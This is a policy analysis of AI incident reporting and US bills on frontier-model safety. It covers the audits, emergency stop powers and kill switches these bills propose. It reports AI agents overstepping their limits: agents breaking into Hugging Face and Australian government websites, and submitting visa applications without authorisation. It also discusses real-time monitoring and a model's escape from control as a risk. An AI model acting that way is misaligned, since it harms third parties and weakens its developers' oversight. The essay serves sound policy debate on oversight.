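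A legal deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If Australia had required a report within 72 hours of discovery, it would have learned of the breach between one and five weeks sooner, depending on when in August OpenAI found it. But OpenAI took at least six weeks to notice the breach. To shorten that time, a regulator would also have to require developers to monitor their agents and keep good records, and then inspect them to check that they do.

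Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm that goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. The company also notifies victims before it fully understands an incident. He said the monitoring let OpenAI warn the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. OpenAI was also searching its records back to November 2025 and had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents.

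OpenAI was already making these changes before the hearing, so the hearing can't have caused them. The search grew out of the Hugging Face break-in. But the switch to immediate notification may be partly due to Anthony Albanese, the prime minister. Less than two weeks before the hearing, he had publicly revealed the breaches and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. OpenAI wants to do business in Australia and was facing possible legal action there. As OSHA does with its press releases, Albanese had given people new information about a company that needed public goodwill.

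US state fines can hardly explain OpenAI's effort. The company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data, so two days of searching cost as much as California's maximum penalty for a violation. Its exposure to lawsuits and lost contracts was presumably much larger.

Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government websites. This is reassuring, but the search depended on Anthropic knowing what to look for. Anthropic's agents had submitted the American visa applications between May and August, as MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) notes, and the company didn't find them until late September.

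Australia is considering a law that would require companies to report such incidents, and OpenAI said it would support one. Kwon said the company had been trying to invent its own standard for voluntary reports and would prefer "clear expectations". This seems believable, because a company that decides for itself when to report will get blamed if it reports late and may alarm people over nothing if it reports too early.

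### Who would decide what is safe enough?

Several American proposals would combine reporting, inspection and emergency powers in one law. They differ most on who judges a developer's safeguards and who can stop a model.

| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who can stop a model | What review the developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) blueprint | Federal regulator, on a fixed cycle | Government examiners, perhaps later with accredited private verifiers | Named senior officials, for up to 72 hours unless they go to court | Expedited court ruling, then appeal |
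| Anthropic's draft bill | Developer writes a safety plan under duties set by law | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Court decides before the model stops |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Developer writes a risk plan, which must keep risk "acceptable" | Independent organisations | No such power in the sponsors' summary | No stop order to review |
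| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security, for shutdown abilities only | Department receives incident reports | Department, after consulting other officials | Presumably an ordinary court challenge |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | The new department | Automatic pause by law, then the department | Presumably an ordinary court challenge |

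ARI would give the government the largest role in setting standards. Every developer that has trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year would publish a safety framework. A regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks and update them on a fixed cycle, using companies' practices and independent research. It could change the technical requirements as methods improved, but could not let the public's margin of safety fall below the previous cycle's level. This would address the main weakness of the state laws, which let a developer set its own standards.

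The blueprint also covers models that a developer uses only internally, so it would have applied to the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in if that model met the threshold. Developers would have to report incidents promptly, and a report could lead to a special examination. They would also tell the regulator every quarter how much of their research was done by AI systems and how closely humans were checking it. If a major change happened between quarterly reports, they would have four business days to report it.

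Finding people who can do all this would be difficult. A federal testing unit with $10 million a year couldn't examine several of the world's most complicated companies, and a weak examiner might give the public false confidence. ARI replies that the government should have dedicated funding and special freedom to hire and pay experts, perhaps through a national laboratory. This is feasible because there are few companies to examine, but a future Congress could cut the money. The system would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

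The FRONTIER Act would rely on private auditors instead. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. The largest developers would have to write plans for managing severe risks, publish reports on their models, disclose safety incidents and undergo independent audits. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, an outside organisation would have to decide whether a company's precautions were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at acceptable levels. Illinois doesn't require its auditors to make that judgment.

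ARI would leave the decision about acceptable risk to the government, and an auditor that depends on developers for its income may accept more risk. The best argument for private auditors is that private organisations can hire experts faster than a government agency can, and that a demanding private auditor is better than none. This argument depends on protecting auditors from pressure by their clients, for instance by paying them through a central fund, as in the Gujarat experiment.

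A safety group also objected that the broader draft behind the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte answers in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill concentrates on the largest developers and gives them clear rules. But the duties in the sponsors' summary cover only disclosure, assessment and audit, so an auditor that found a model dangerous could report it, and somebody else would need the power to act.

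OpenAI supports the bill's audits but hasn't endorsed the rest. On the day of Hawley's letter, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, published the company's own plan, which calls for mandatory national rules, support for state laws that strengthen safety, standards written jointly by the leading developers, and global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities" (IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). None of these proposals includes a specific power to stop a model. Critics can fairly object that companies would be writing the standards they have to meet. OpenAI could reply that its call for mandatory rules leaves the final decision to Congress, and that developers know the most about what is technically possible. Their knowledge is a good reason to consult them, but ARI's plan would also do so,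 without letting them write the rules.

### Who could stop a model?

The June order against Fable 5 is a useful test of the emergency powers in these proposals. Under ARI's blueprint, senior officials named in the law could have halted the model immediately, as the Commerce Department did on Friday 12 June. But by the following Monday evening, they would have had to ask a court for more time or let the order lapse. The order would have stayed in force while the court considered it on an expedited schedule, but not indefinitely. To win, the government would have needed substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, which it did not show publicly in June.

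If a mistaken order lasted 72 hours, the imaginary developer that loses $30 million for each day of delay would lose $90 million. That seems acceptable if officials use the power rarely and only for severe threats. ARI also wants developers to halt work whenever someone disputes whether a safeguard is adequate, until the dispute is resolved. This provision is more worrying for a company because the blueprint sets neither a 72-hour limit nor a standard of evidence for it. An examiner could hold up a release for months by continuing to disagree. ARI replies that each framework would state the conditions for stopping in advance, so developers could foresee most disputes, but a deadline for resolving them would still help.

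A draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress would require the government to go to court before halting a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) sets out the terms. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm above the thresholds in California's SB 53 (50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

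Under these rules, Fable 5 would probably have stayed on sale while the department argued its case, and on the public evidence the department might well have lost. Anthropic, the company that suffered most from the June order, is therefore proposing a rule that would make another such order much harder. The rule could still be a good one, since a judge would have asked questions that nobody had to answer in June. But a model could do irreversible harm while lawyers prepare the case. Anthropic's defenders can reply that judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency, and that the government wouldn't have to wait for a disaster because the test is foreseeable risk.

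Under the draft, outside evaluators would have to report any imminent risk of the listed kinds to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. This would give the department better evidence to take to court than a report from another company's researchers. But most warning signs, like the Hugging Face break-in, will probably fall well below the harm thresholds, so examiners also need milder powers, such as ordering better monitoring.

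Amodei went further in his post of 30 November. He suggested mandatory risk assessments before companies train or internally use advanced models, safety thresholds they must meet before continuing, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to develop its successor. A developer could presumably still sell the model during the wait, so this should cost much less than delaying a release. But the wait would be hard to enforce from outside, because only people with access to the company's systems could see which models its researchers were using. It would therefore work much better with embedded evaluators, whom Amodei also wants to make compulsory.

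Some safety experts objected that Amodei's plan wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances. He considers stopping development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian countries might then build advanced AI first. A speed limit on development has the same weakness if other countries ignore it, but a short delay gives up less of a lead than a ban.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown in certain emergencies. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill wouldn't have covered that break-in, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. To be covered, a system must also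 have earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, this might exclude a newly released model, such as Fable 5 in June.

The bill has the narrower purpose of making companies keep a working way to shut down widely used systems. That is worth having whatever happens in their laboratories, and Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure. But the penalties would need revising. A company could be fined $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. If a shutdown cost the imaginary developer $30 million a day, it would save $10 million a day by disobeying. For a developer that earns $500 million a year, the same fine would be about 15 times its daily revenue. A court order against the company's executives would probably be harder to ignore than the fine.

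Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would halt the most advanced AI development until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Until then, developers couldn't train, modify or fine-tune models above 10^25 operations, or release new ones. The bill would also ban AI that surpassed people at most kinds of thinking or could disempower humanity. Individuals who recklessly broke some of its rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026).

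Critics warn that this would weaken the United States against its competitors. Supporters answer that safeguards have to come before AI becomes too capable to manage, and Sanders adds that the companies' leaders admit they don't fully understand the technology. In practice, a ban on modifying models could also prevent a developer from retraining one to fix a dangerous flaw, unless the law made an exception. The pause would last until the department had staff, so a government that opposed the new rules could prolong it by not hiring anyone, or shorten it by hiring people who would write weak rules.

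### What Congress and the White House may do next

None of these proposals had become law by early December, and the bills will expire if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a wider AI package in December. But even the parts of that package that had passed committee in July hadn't reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Another bipartisan plan exists only as an outline, which three House members released on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

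State laws are the main obstacle to a deal. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Trahan has since proposed overriding only state laws that protect people less than the federal rule does, but Obernolte hasn't agreed, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, while ARI's blueprint would let states require more than the federal rule.

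Trahan's version will have better prospects in January, when Democrats take control of both houses, including the committee that has the bill. If President Trump, who has said that regulation shouldn't stifle AI, vetoes it, they will still need Republican votes to reach the two-thirds of each house required to override him. With at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Democrats would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted. Keeping Obernolte's support therefore makes a bill more valuable than its wording alone suggests.

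The administration's Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to send Trump its recommendations. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) dates the start of that period to 15 October, when the group adopted its charter, so the report is due on 12 February 2027. It is to cover AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Under its charter, the group will also reportedly consider whether the law should require developers to tell the government about breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Trahan objects that a task force is no substitute for a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. The group discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

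The task force also gives the same officials several tools. Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, is building the system through which developers will report incidents. He is also the Pentagon official who insisted in September that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk. Another vice chair, Andrew Ferguson, runs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating the developers. Officials who can see all the evidence may respond faster, but a company may tell them as little as it can because they could sue it or exclude it from contracts. ARI's rules on automated research offer a partial remedy, under which a developer would face no penalty for a truthful disclosure alone. The task force could recommend the same protection for incident reports, along with a penalty for companies that hide incidents.
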